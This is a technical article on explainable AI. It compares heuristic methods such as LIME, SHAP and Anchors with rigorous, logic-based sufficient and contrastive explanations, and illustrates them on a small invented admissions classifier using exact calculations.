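# Rigorous and heuristic explanations of machine-learning decisions

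## What separates a heuristic explanation from a rigorous one?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research concerned with explaining why a model produced a particular output. It is needed because many accurate models are too complicated for people to read. A bank may have every number in its loan-scoring network and still be unable to tell a rejected applicant which parts of the application led to the rejection. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have developed many methods that give such an answer for already trained models.

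Most of these methods use sampling or approximation to produce heuristic explanations, without proving that they hold for every input. A smaller body of work produces rigorous explanations, which have an exact definition and are proven to meet it for the model in question.

### Classifiers, features and instances

The model is usually a classifier, a function that maps every combination of feature values to a class. A feature is one property of the input, such as an applicant's income bracket or whether a review contains a certain word. The class is the decision, such as "approve" or "decline". The instance is the particular input whose classification someone wants explained.

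The feature space is the set of all possible combinations of feature values. Four yes/no features give 16 combinations, 16 features give 65,536, and 50 give more than a quadrillion. The space includes combinations that never occur in practice, such as a 19-year-old loan applicant with thirty years of employment. A rigorous explanation in its plain form has to hold for these combinations too.

When every feature is a yes/no question and there are only two classes, the classifier is a function from yes/no inputs to one yes/no output (a Boolean function), however the model does its arithmetic. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) gives the example of a tiny neural network that computes max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0) and outputs yes when the result is above zero. On all four possible inputs, its output is the same as "x₁ OR x₂". A network with different weights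 could make the same four decisions, and for the purpose of explaining those decisions it would be the same classifier.

### Scores or sets, queries or internals

Feature attribution methods explain a decision by scoring the features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which returns a short list of weighted features. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to give every feature an importance value.

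Other methods select only some of the features. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents one such method. If a model rates the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, the explanation may consist of the words "not" and "bad".

An explanation that gives a set of features has the advantage of being easier to test. If it claims that two words are enough to produce a positive verdict, then a sentence that contains both and gets a negative verdict is a counterexample. It is harder to say what observation would refute a weight of 0.3 on "headache". Feature-based explanations still have no agreed formal definition, as Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position*. But scores are not inherently heuristic. Lundberg and Lee define theirs exactly, but computing them exactly is hard, so software normally estimates them.

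Methods also differ in what they need from the model. LIME and Anchors only query it, feeding it altered copies of the instance and recording the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues chose to treat the model as a black box so that their methods would work on any classifier, including future ones. Such methods are usually called "model-agnostic". Model-aware methods read the model's internals, such as a network's weights or a table of probabilities, and the logic-based ones translate these into logical constraints.

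A method that reads a model's internals can still be heuristic. Four of the six methods that Lundberg and Lee describe for approximating SHAP values use the structure of a particular type of model, and their results are still approximations. A method can also be rigorous without reading the internals if it queries every point in the feature space, since that proves whatever it finds. But at a million queries a second, this would take about 36 years for a classifier with 50 yes/no features. For models of realistic size, proving something therefore requires reasoning about many inputs at once, which can't be done without access to the model's internals.

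### An admissions classifier small enough to print

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) uses an invented university admissions classifier small enough to inspect completely. Its four yes/no features are whether the applicant has work experience (W), is applying for the first time (F), passed the entrance exam (E) and met the expected grade average (G).

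The classifier is a naive Bayes model. It starts from a prior probability of admission, here 0.30, and adjusts it for each feature, treating the features as independent within each class. Each adjustment depends on how often the feature is present in each class. The rate in the "admit" class is one minus the feature's false negative rate, and the rate in the "reject" class is its false positive rate. For a feature that the applicant lacks, the classifier uses one minus the rate for each class.

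| Feature | Present in the "admit" class | Present in the "reject" class |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| F | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| G | 0.97 | 0.11 |

For an applicant who has W, F and E but not G, the weight in favour of admission is 0.30 × 0.96 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.03, or about 0.00242. The weight against is 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.89, or about 0.00187. Dividing the weight in favour by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.5642. The classifier's threshold for admission is 0.50, so it admits this applicant. Repeating the calculation for all 16 possible applicants gives the full decision table, whose last column lists which of three combinations of features each admitted applicant has.

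| W | F | E | G | Probability of admission | Decision | Combination present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | 0.0002 | reject | |
| − | − | − | + | 0.0426 | reject | |
| − | − | + | − | 0.0006 | reject | |
| − | − | + | + | 0.1438 | reject | |
| − | + | − | − | 0.0016 | reject | |
| − | + | − | + | 0.2933 | reject | |
| − | + | + | − | 0.0060 | reject | |
| − | + | + | + | 0.6105 | admit | FEG |
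| + | − | − | − | 0.0354 | reject | |
| + | − | − | + | 0.9057 | admit | WG |
| + | − | + | − | 0.1218 | reject | |
| + | − | + | + | 0.9732 | admit | WG |
| + | + | − | − | 0.2552 | reject | |
| + | + | − | + | 0.9890 | admit | WG |
| + | + | + | − | 0.5642 | admit | WFE |
| + | + | + | + | 0.9971 | admit | WG, WFE, FEG |

Six of the 16 inputs lead to admission, and they are exactly the ones that contain WG, WFE or FEG. The decisions based on the priors and error rates can therefore be written as one Boolean function: admit if (W AND G) OR (W AND F AND E) OR (F AND E AND G).

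### "Usually" and "always"

The applicant + + − − has work experience and is applying for the first time, but failed the exam and has poor grades. Why does the classifier reject this applicant?

Poor grades alone do not guarantee rejection, since only seven of the eight rows of the table with G absent end in rejection. The precision of an explanation is the probability that the decision stays the same when one holds the named features fixed and draws the rest from a stated distribution. If all eight rows are equally likely, "poor grades" has a precision of 87.5%. If one draws the other three features from the distribution that the naive Bayes model implies, the precision rises to 99.3%, because the exception, an applicant with poor grades but everything else in their favour, is rare. This is above the 95% threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues use for an anchor. A random sample of a hundred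 applicants with poor grades from this distribution would contain no exception about half the time.

The exception exists all the same. The applicant + + + − has poor grades and gets in.

Adding the failed exam to the explanation removes the problem. All four rows that lack both E and G end in rejection, so these two values are sufficient to fix the decision, whatever values the other features take. Both are needed, because poor grades alone do not guarantee rejection, and the applicant + + − + failed the exam but was admitted. Shih and colleagues list this pair as the only minimal explanation of the rejection. It is longer than the explanation that poor grades usually lead to rejection, but its truth does not depend on anybody's view of which applicants are likely to apply.

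An explanation that only usually holds can fit opposite decisions. In a fictional example from Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, two friends, Bessie and Clive, apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank approves Bessie and declines Clive, but gives both the same explanation: their age and income ranges. The admissions table has the same problem, since "poor grades" is true of both the rejected + + − − and the admitted + + + −. A sufficient set of feature values cannot fit two applicants who receive different decisions.

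Ribeiro and colleagues promised only local fidelity, meaning that a LIME explanation should match the model's behaviour near the instance being explained, and they warned that features which matter locally may not matter globally. In *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, a 2020 overview of the logic-based work, Ignatiev grants that such explanations are meant to be local but questions how useful they are to a human decision maker. Ignatiev argues that an explanation should be "provably correct for the entire feature space".

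I think part of this dispute is really about what an explanation is for.

If 99.3% is good enough for the purpose, the shorter explanation may well be better. But an applicant appealing against a rejection may want to find the one exception.

Correctness here means that the explanation is true of the model, whether or not the model is right about the world. The table proves that this classifier rejects anyone with a failed exam and poor grades, but not that such people would make bad students or that 0.30 was a sensible prior. Shih and colleagues also explain a classifier that predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 key votes, with 91.0% accuracy. For one Republican it classifies correctly, nine of the 16 votes are enough to fix the decision. The same procedure would give an equally well-proved explanation for a member it misclassified.

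### From LIME to 2026

LIME appeared in 2016, SHAP in 2017 and Anchors in early 2018. Compiled explanations followed in mid-2018, when Shih and colleagues translated entire classifiers into a form of Boolean circuit and computed explanations from the circuit. Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche had published a method for this kind of translation, for naive Bayes classifiers, in 2003.

Solver-based explanations followed at the AAAI conference in early 2019. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) write the model as a set of constraints instead of compiling it. They then use a solver, a program that decides whether constraints have a solution, to check whether any input with the named values receives a different decision. They credit the compiled approach as a first step towards guarantees, but object that the compiled model can be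 exponentially large. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, describes the two proposals as independent and their definitions as equivalent. The terms PI-explanation, abductive explanation and sufficient reason all remain in use in the literature and mean the same thing.

Ten years after LIME, heuristic methods still dominate practice. *XAI-Arena* (2026) counts SHAP and LIME among the methods in common use. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 70.6% reported using feature attribution. Only 29.4% had chosen their method for its rigorous research backing, while 52.9% cited ease of implementation or documentation, and 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample was small, and about three-quarters of respondents found the methods at least moderately helpful. The same team had a language model classify 617 explainability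 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as formally defining what the explanation was supposed to achieve.

Logic-based explanations are precisely defined but hard to compute for large models. Marques-Silva, who helped found the solver-based line of research and is a severe critic of the heuristic one, reports efficient algorithms for several families of models and practical success with fairly complex ensembles. For neural networks, however, he sees no observable improvement since 2019 in computing plain explanations, which cover the whole feature space. Much of the work on larger networks now offers a guarantee that holds only within some distance of the instance. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses such a restriction to scale to a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier,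 on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also reports results for deep networks that earlier logic-based techniques could not handle.

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) state that finding the smallest sufficient set of features remains intractable for neural networks in general. They obtain such sets by restricting how features may interact inside the network. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) criticizes proved explanations for their length, since they often involve more features than a person can take in.

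The two communities have begun to borrow from each other. *Verified SHAP* (2026) applies neural-network verification, a technique from the rigorous side, to SHAP values, the best-known scores from the heuristic side. The method computes exact values, or proved bounds when exact values would take too long, and researchers can use the results to test the estimators that practitioners run.

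## How do LIME, SHAP and Anchors arrive at their explanations?

LIME, SHAP and Anchors all learn about a model by changing parts of the instance and recording the model's output. They differ in which changes they make and in what they compute from the outputs. The admissions classifier makes these differences easy to see, because with only 16 possible applicants one can compute exactly what each method would otherwise estimate. The example throughout is the applicant + + + +, whom the classifier admits. This applicant has work experience (W), is applying for the first time (F), passed the exam (E) and has good grades (G).

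### LIME fits a simple model near the instance

LIME requires a description of the instance in pieces that a person can recognize. These are words for a text and superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike) for an image. The model may use different features internally, as long as LIME can turn any combination of present and absent pieces back into an input for the model.

Ribeiro and colleagues make each altered copy by choosing at random how many pieces to keep and which ones. They drop the other words or grey out the other superpixels, then record the model's output, usually the probability of the class in question. Each copy receives a weight that depends on its distance D from the original. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, gives the standard weight as exp(−D²/σ²), where the kernel width σ controls how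 quickly the weight falls with distance.

LIME then fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the weighted copies. It looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the copies z, f is the model's output and π is the weight. In the original paper the surrogate is a weighted sum of at most K pieces. Finding the best K pieces would take too long, so a standard shortcut (the Lasso) selects K of them and least squares then sets their coefficients. Those coefficients are the explanation.

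LIME approximates at every step. The kernel width defines the neighbourhood, a greyed-out patch stands in for a missing part of the image, a few thousand copies represent all the possible ones, and a straight-line formula replaces the model. The admissions example shows the effect of the neighbourhood alone. Suppose LIME samples all 16 applicants equally often, keeps all four features and treats admission as 1 and rejection as 0. With the standard kernel, each feature that a copy lacks then multiplies that copy's weight by the same factor.

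| Factor for each missing feature | Coefficient of W and of G | Coefficient of F and of E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (distance ignored) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 1/9 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

All four coefficients approach zero as the factor does. This happens because applicant + + + + can lose any single feature and still get in, so no feature affects the decision in a small enough neighbourhood. Neither the classifier nor the applicant determines which row is correct.

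The fit is also imperfect at the instance itself. In the first row, the surrogate gives this applicant a score of 1.125, although the model's output is 1 and can never be higher. Yet this is an easy case for LIME, because a weighted sum and a cutoff can always reproduce the decisions of a naive Bayes classifier with yes/no features. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model is highly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They add that no set of superpixels can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They propose measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the sampled copies and reporting the result with the explanation.

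Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same instance can also produce different explanations. Many of the variants surveyed by Knab and colleagues try to fix this instability. Drawing more samples helps, but takes longer.

### SHAP divides up the difference from the average

SHAP takes its formula from a 1953 result in game theory by Lloyd Shapley, on how to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let v(S) be the output one would expect if one knew only the features in the set S. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

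φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. There is a more intuitive way to put this. Reveal the instance's features one at a time, note how much the expected output changes when feature i appears, and average that change over all possible orders.

For + + + +, if all values of the unknown features are equally likely, v(S) is the share that the classifier admits among applicants with the features in S.

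| Features known to be present | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| W alone, or G alone | 5/8 |
| F alone, or E alone | 1/2 |
| W and G | 1 |
| any other pair | 3/4 |
| any three, or all four | 1 |

Adding W to the empty set raises v from 3/8 to 5/8, a gain of 1/4, and the formula gives this step a weight of 1/4. Adding W to F or to E also gains 1/4, and adding it to G gains 3/8. Each of those steps has a weight of 1/12. The three steps from a pair to a triple each gain 1/4 and also have a weight of 1/12. Adding W last gains nothing. The weighted gains sum to 1/16 + 7/96 + 1/16 = 19/96.

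G has the same role in the classifier as W, so its value is also 19/96. The same calculation gives F and E 11/96 each. The four values sum to 60/96, or 5/8, which is the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 3/8.

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and LIME's score of 1.125 violates it. They add two more properties. Missingness means that a feature absent from the instance gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features, that feature's score must not fall. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties, which removes the need to choose a kernel by intuition.

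But the theorem does not specify v, so someone has to decide what it means not to know a feature. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the known values, so the unknown features vary as they do among cases that share those values. This is hard to estimate, so they also suggest assuming that the features are independent and drawing the unknown values without regard to the known ones. Software that does this may query the model about a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions generally give different Shapley values unless the features are independent, as they are in the calculation above.

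A third option compares the instance with one fixed reference. If the reference is an applicant with none of the four features, W and G get 1/3 each and F and E get 1/6 each, so the scores sum to 1 instead of 5/8. The classifier and the applicant have not changed, and the arithmetic is exact in both cases. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature attribution method is free of such assumptions, and they want researchers to report them alongside the scores. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

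The number of sets is the other difficulty. Four features have 16 subsets, but 30 have more than a billion, and each v(S) is itself an average that software has to estimate. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression of LIME's kind recovers the Shapley values exactly if it covers every subset and uses the right weights. For a subset with s of the n features, the weight is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

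where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, this gives 1/4 to each single feature and each triple and 1/8 to each pair. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, which forces the regression to match the average output and the actual output. Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose estimator, runs this regression on a sample of the subsets.

*Consistency* can also mean that such an estimator's results converge to the true values as the sample grows to include every subset. Practical samples are often orders of magnitude smaller, as *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes, so convergence alone does not tell a user how far off a particular score is. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) adds that regression estimates are biased and that attempts to remove the bias have usually made them much noisier.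 In its experiments, which allowed 10 to 640 evaluations per feature, one of its own tree-based estimators could beat a leading competitor by several orders of magnitude with the larger samples.

*PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for feature interactions to the regression and reports more accurate estimates than Kernel SHAP's. The computation needed for that regression grows with the square of the number of terms.

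### The same scores can hide different sufficient sets

The applicant + + + + might want to know which of these qualifications would have been enough without the others. W and G together would have been enough, because the classifier admits everyone who has both. W and F would not, because it rejects + + − −. The scores 19/96, 11/96, 11/96 and 19/96 do not contain this information.

The two features with the highest scores form a sufficient set only by coincidence, as a second, admittedly strange, classifier shows. It admits + + + +, + − − + and the four applicants who have exactly one of the four features, and rejects everyone else. Under the same uniform distribution, the Shapley values for + + + + are again 19/96 for W and G and 11/96 for F and E.

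In this classifier, W and G are not sufficient, because the applicant + + − + has both and is rejected. Changing any one feature of + + + + to − also leads to rejection, so only the full set of four is sufficient. Most of W's score now comes from the orders in which W appears last, and those orders contributed nothing in the original classifier. Averaging over the orders hides this difference, so a user who saw only the exact scores could not tell whether two of the qualifications were enough or whether the applicant needed all four.

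### Anchors searches for a rule that usually holds

Anchors addresses the question of sufficiency directly, but settles for "almost always". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, a short forerunner of the main Anchors paper, introduced precision as the measure of how often a rule holds. For a rule A, an instance x and a distribution D over altered inputs,

prec(A) = E [ 1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0 ], with z drawn from D(z | A)

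In D(z | A), the features in A keep their values from the instance and D supplies the others. A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a chosen threshold τ. A rule's coverage is the probability that an input drawn from D satisfies the rule. Among the anchors it finds, the method selects the one with the greatest coverage, because that rule describes more of the model's behaviour.

The search starts from an empty rule and adds one feature at a time. In each round it must find the most precise extended rule without using too many queries on poor candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a gambler's choice among slot machines, where each candidate rule is a machine and a draw from D pays out if the decision stays the same. The algorithm repeatedly samples the candidate with the best average and, among the others, the one with the highest plausible precision, until the two are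 far enough apart. It then samples the better rule until it can determine with confidence whether the rule's precision is above or below τ.

For the applicant + + + +, with uniform sampling and a precision threshold of 0.70, the table of v(S) above gives the precisions without any sampling, because precision equals v(S) when the applicant is admitted and the outputs are 0 or 1. Single features have a precision of at most 5/8, so none of them passes. All six pairs pass, since {W, G} has a precision of 1 and the other five have 3/4. The rule "work experience and first application" is therefore an acceptable anchor for admission, although the classifier rejects the applicant + + − −, who satisfies it.

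Whether the search returns that rule depends on the version. The simple greedy version extends W or G with the feature that gives the highest precision, so it returns {W, G}. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps several candidates and returns the passing rule with the greatest coverage. Every pair covers a quarter of the applicants, so {W, G} and {W, F} tie on coverage.

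Raising the threshold to the usual 0.95 solves the problem here because the feature space is so small that a single exception pushes any rule below 0.95. It would not be enough with 50 yes/no features, where a two-feature rule covers about 281 trillion inputs and a precision of 0.95 under uniform sampling allows about 14 trillion exceptions.

### What the Anchors guarantee promises

The method does come with a statistical guarantee:

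P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

In this inequality, the threshold τ allows some inputs to break the rule, and δ allows for an unlucky sample that makes a bad rule look good. Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.05. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) use 0.6 in *MAnchors* and describe it as the method's default. Taken literally, the inequality then requires only 40% confidence that the rule meets the threshold.

The promise also holds only for inputs drawn from D, and D varies a lot in practice. For tables of data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the rule's features fixed and fill in the others from a real row of the dataset. For images, they keep some superpixels and paste another picture over the rest, producing images they call "admittedly bizarre". For text, their paper replaces words with similar words of the same grammatical type. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) report in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*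 that the official software instead replaces words by default with a placeholder meaning "unknown word". The resulting sentences may make no sense. A rule with a precision of 0.97 under one of these schemes may have a very different precision under another.

Lopardo and colleagues analysed an idealized version of Anchors that tries every possible rule. They applied it to linear text classifiers, where it is easy to see which words matter. Under their assumptions, it picks only words that favour the decision, starting with the most influential. In their experiments, the official software behaved in broadly the same way, although it chooses at random when several anchors qualify.

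Anchors for instances near a decision boundary can be very specific. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gives a man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor has to include nine of his twelve attributes, so it applies to hardly anyone else. They suggest that a LIME explanation may be more informative in such cases.

### Why they are popular

Because LIME, Kernel SHAP and Anchors only query the model, users can replace a random forest with a neural network and keep the same explanation software. Explanation time depends on the number of queries and how long the model takes to answer each one. In 2016 tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME explained a random forest of 1,000 trees from 5,000 samples in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining an image network took about ten minutes.

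Yu and colleagues report a similar spread for Anchors. Their own variant stores rough rules from earlier explanations and adapts them to new instances.

| Model and task | Anchors, average seconds | MAnchors, average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, income | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Neural network, income | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Random forest, income | 8.51 | 4.02 |
| Random forest, sentiment of reviews | 32.10 | 18.92 |
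| YOLOv8, images | 61.34 | 31.91 |
| Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, sentiment of reviews | 513.06 | 58.70 |

"Seconds per answer" is therefore a fair estimate for tabular data but not for language models. The faster variant needs 87% fewer samples for Llama 3, but its rules are about one word longer on average.

The explanations also help people notice when a classifier has learned the wrong thing, without a proof over the whole feature space. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

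To test Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict what a model would do with new inputs, or to say that they didn't know. On an income model, the students' predictions were right 54.8% of the time without explanations, 68.3% after one LIME explanation and 100% after one anchor. They made fewer predictions with anchors, because they could see when the rule did not apply. On one task involving questions about an image, they did slightly worse with LIME than with no explanation. The study was small and all the students had some training in machine learning, but it measures whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour, which a proof of correctness does not.

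Knab and colleagues counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025. Yu and colleagues mention that Anchors has been used in COVID-19 triage and to analyse vegetation maps. BIS's *Managing explanations* (2025) describes explainability as essential for regulatory compliance and consumer trust. In a commentary on that paper, CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, advises banks to include SHAP and LIME tests in their independent reviews of AI systems.

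Several recent variants of LIME replace one of its approximations with another. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate, which may miss a curved or branching decision boundary. *LIME-LLM* (2026) changes the samples. Deleting random words often makes a sentence incoherent, so the method has a language model write a fluent alternative for each pattern of kept and removed words. The samples then look more like real text, but the explanation depends on what the language model writes.

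*RoPE-LIME* (2026) goes furthest by explaining text generated by a large model, which may be closed to outsiders, without querying that model again. Instead, a smaller open model scores how likely the same text would be after changes to the prompt. This saves many expensive queries, but the scores describe the large model only to the extent that the small one behaves like it.

Sampling isn't always faster than exact methods. For tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (Iser, 2024) points to two exact methods that run faster than Anchors.

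## What exactly does a rigorous explanation guarantee?

A rigorous explanation guarantees that every input with the named feature values gets the same decision, including inputs nobody has ever seen. Unlike an anchor, whose guarantee is statistical, it doesn't depend on a distribution of inputs or a threshold.

### Sufficient, with nothing to spare

Let v be the instance, f the classifier and S a set of features. In the definition that Marques-Silva gives, S is sufficient if

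for every x in the feature space: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve. The set of all features is always sufficient, because the only input that matches the instance on every feature is the instance itself. An explanation that attributes a rejection to the applicant's entire application would therefore be sufficient, even though it doesn't identify which parts led to the decision.

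The definition therefore also requires S to be minimal, meaning that removing any feature from S makes it insufficient. A set that meets both conditions is called a sufficient reason. Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, because we can start with the full set of features and remove them one at a time until removing any other would make the set insufficient.

A sufficient set S is minimal if no smaller subset of it is sufficient. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, point out that this can be checked by removing one feature at a time. Holding more features fixed can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so if any smaller subset were sufficient, S minus some single feature would be too. A set of 20 features therefore needs only 20 checks, although it has more than a million subsets.

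Different researchers have given this concept three names. Shih and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as the PI-explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues called it an abductive explanation, after abduction, the search for hypotheses that, together with a background theory, account for an observation. Here the hypotheses are the instance's feature values, the background theory is the model, and the observation is the decision. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) called it a sufficient reason in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*.

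### Prime implicants and the admissions example

"PI" stands for prime implicant, a concept that logicians and engineers were using in the 1950s to simplify Boolean functions. An implicant is a combination of input values that guarantees the output yes. It is prime if removing any one of those values destroys the guarantee. The admissions classifier computes (W AND G) OR (W AND F AND E) OR (F AND E AND G), and its prime implicants are WG, WFE and FEG.

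A sufficient reason for an admission is a prime implicant that the applicant satisfies. The applicant + + + + satisfies all three prime implicants, so this decision has three sufficient reasons. WFE is longer than WG, but it is still minimal in the sense that none of its features can be dropped, because the classifier rejects − + + −, + − + − and + + − −. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is a separate and much harder problem.

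To explain a rejection, we take the prime implicants of the opposite function, which outputs yes for the rejected applicants. The applicant + + − − matches only one of these implicants, which combines a failed exam with poor grades.

Reading sufficient reasons off the formula works here because the formula happens to list every prime implicant. Darwiche and Hirth give an example where this fails: (X AND Z) OR (Y AND NOT Z). If X and Y are both true, the output is yes whatever Z is, so X AND Y is also a prime implicant, which the formula does not list. For an instance with all three true, someone relying on the formula would find the reason X AND Z but miss X AND Y.

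A sufficient reason can also be narrower than it needs to be when features have more than two values, because it repeats the instance's own values. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, describes a decision tree with cut-offs at ages 18 and 40 and at body mass indexes (BMIs) of 25, 27 and 30. The tree outputs yes for a person aged 42 with a BMI of 28, and the only sufficient reason is that the person is at least 40 and has a BMI from 27 up to 30. This is correct, but the tree also outputs yes for anyone of at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25, and for anyone of at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27. Darwiche discusses a recent extension, the "general reason", that can express these wider conditions. For yes/no features, general reasons and sufficient reasons are the same.

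### What would have changed the decision?

People often want to know why they did not get a different decision. In *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, Liu and Lorini (2021) invent a bank that lends only to employed people who are male or own property. Alice is employed, but she is not male and rents a flat, so the bank rejects her. The sufficient reason is that she is neither male nor an owner, but changing either fact alone would reverse the decision.

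Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, made this idea precise. A set of features Y can change the decision if

there is an x in the feature space such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v)

A contrastive explanation is a set with this property from which no feature can be dropped.

The applicant + + + + can lose any single qualification and still get in, so no single feature is a contrastive explanation. Losing both F and E leaves + − − +, which the classifier also admits. Losing any of the other five pairs leads to rejection, so the contrastive explanations are {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G} and {E, G}.

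We can also derive these five sets from the three sufficient reasons, without looking at the classifier again. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and the proof takes three steps.

1. Y can change the decision exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient. Both statements mean that some input agrees with the instance outside Y and gets a different class.
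2. The features outside Y are not sufficient exactly when they contain no sufficient reason. Any set that contains a sufficient reason is sufficient, and dropping features from a sufficient set until no more can go leaves a sufficient reason.
3. The features outside Y contain no sufficient reason exactly when every sufficient reason has at least one feature in Y. In other words, Y is a hitting set.

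So the sets that can change the decision are the hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and the minimal sets that can change it are the minimal hitting sets.

For + + + +, a hitting set has to meet WG, WFE and FEG. If it contains W, it meets the first two and needs one of F, E or G to meet the third. If it does not contain W, it needs G to meet WG and either F or E to meet WFE. That gives the same five pairs.

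Conversely, the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. If a set of features S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation, changing the features in that explanation can change the decision while S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. If S is not sufficient, changing features outside it can change the decision, so those features contain a contrastive explanation that shares nothing with S. Ignatiev and colleagues derived this result from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theorem about diagnosing faulty systems. Software that lists one kind of explanation can use the result to list the other.

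| Applicant (W F E G) | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | admit | {W, G}, {W, F, E}, {F, E, G} | {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G}, {E, G} |
| + + + − | admit | {W, F, E} | {W}, {F}, {E} |
| + − − + | admit | {W, G} | {W}, {G} |
| + + − − | reject | {E, G} | {E}, {G} |
| − − − + | reject | {W, F}, {W, E} | {W}, {F, E} |

The rejected applicant + + − − would probably find the last column more useful, because it shows that passing the exam or getting better grades would have been enough. Alice may be able to buy a flat, but a contrastive explanation does not take into account whether a person can make the change.

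It also lists only which features to change, not their new values. A yes/no feature can change in only one way, but when a feature has more than two values, some changes can reverse the decision while others don't. In another of Darwiche's examples, a classifier diagnoses a disease in Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. Weight and blood type together form a contrastive explanation, but only three of the six ways to change both reverse the diagnosis. For example, the diagnosis is reversed if Lara is underweight with type O, but not if she is underweight with type AB.

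With more than two classes, the new decision may not be the one the person wanted. Someone with a small loan might ask what would have secured a large one, and a contrastive explanation could give a change that leads to no loan at all. Darwiche fixes this by merging "small loan" and "declined" into one class, so any change of class means a large loan. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, compute causes for both the actual outcome and the alternative, so the two can be compared directly.

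### Necessary, relevant and irrelevant features

Some questions concern a single feature, such as whether age played any part in a decision. Huang and colleagues call a feature necessary if it occurs in every sufficient reason, relevant if it occurs in at least one, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. For the rejected applicant (+ + − −), the exam and the grades are necessary, while work experience and first application are irrelevant. For the admitted applicant (+ + + +), all four features are relevant and none is necessary.

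Necessity is easy to test. A feature is necessary if changing it alone can change the decision. By the duality, such a feature is a contrastive explanation on its own.

Relevance is harder to test than necessity, because a feature may matter only in combination with others. Huang and colleagues prove this for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class. Testing necessity takes polynomial time for these models, but testing relevance is NP-hard, so no relevance test is likely to be fast in every case.

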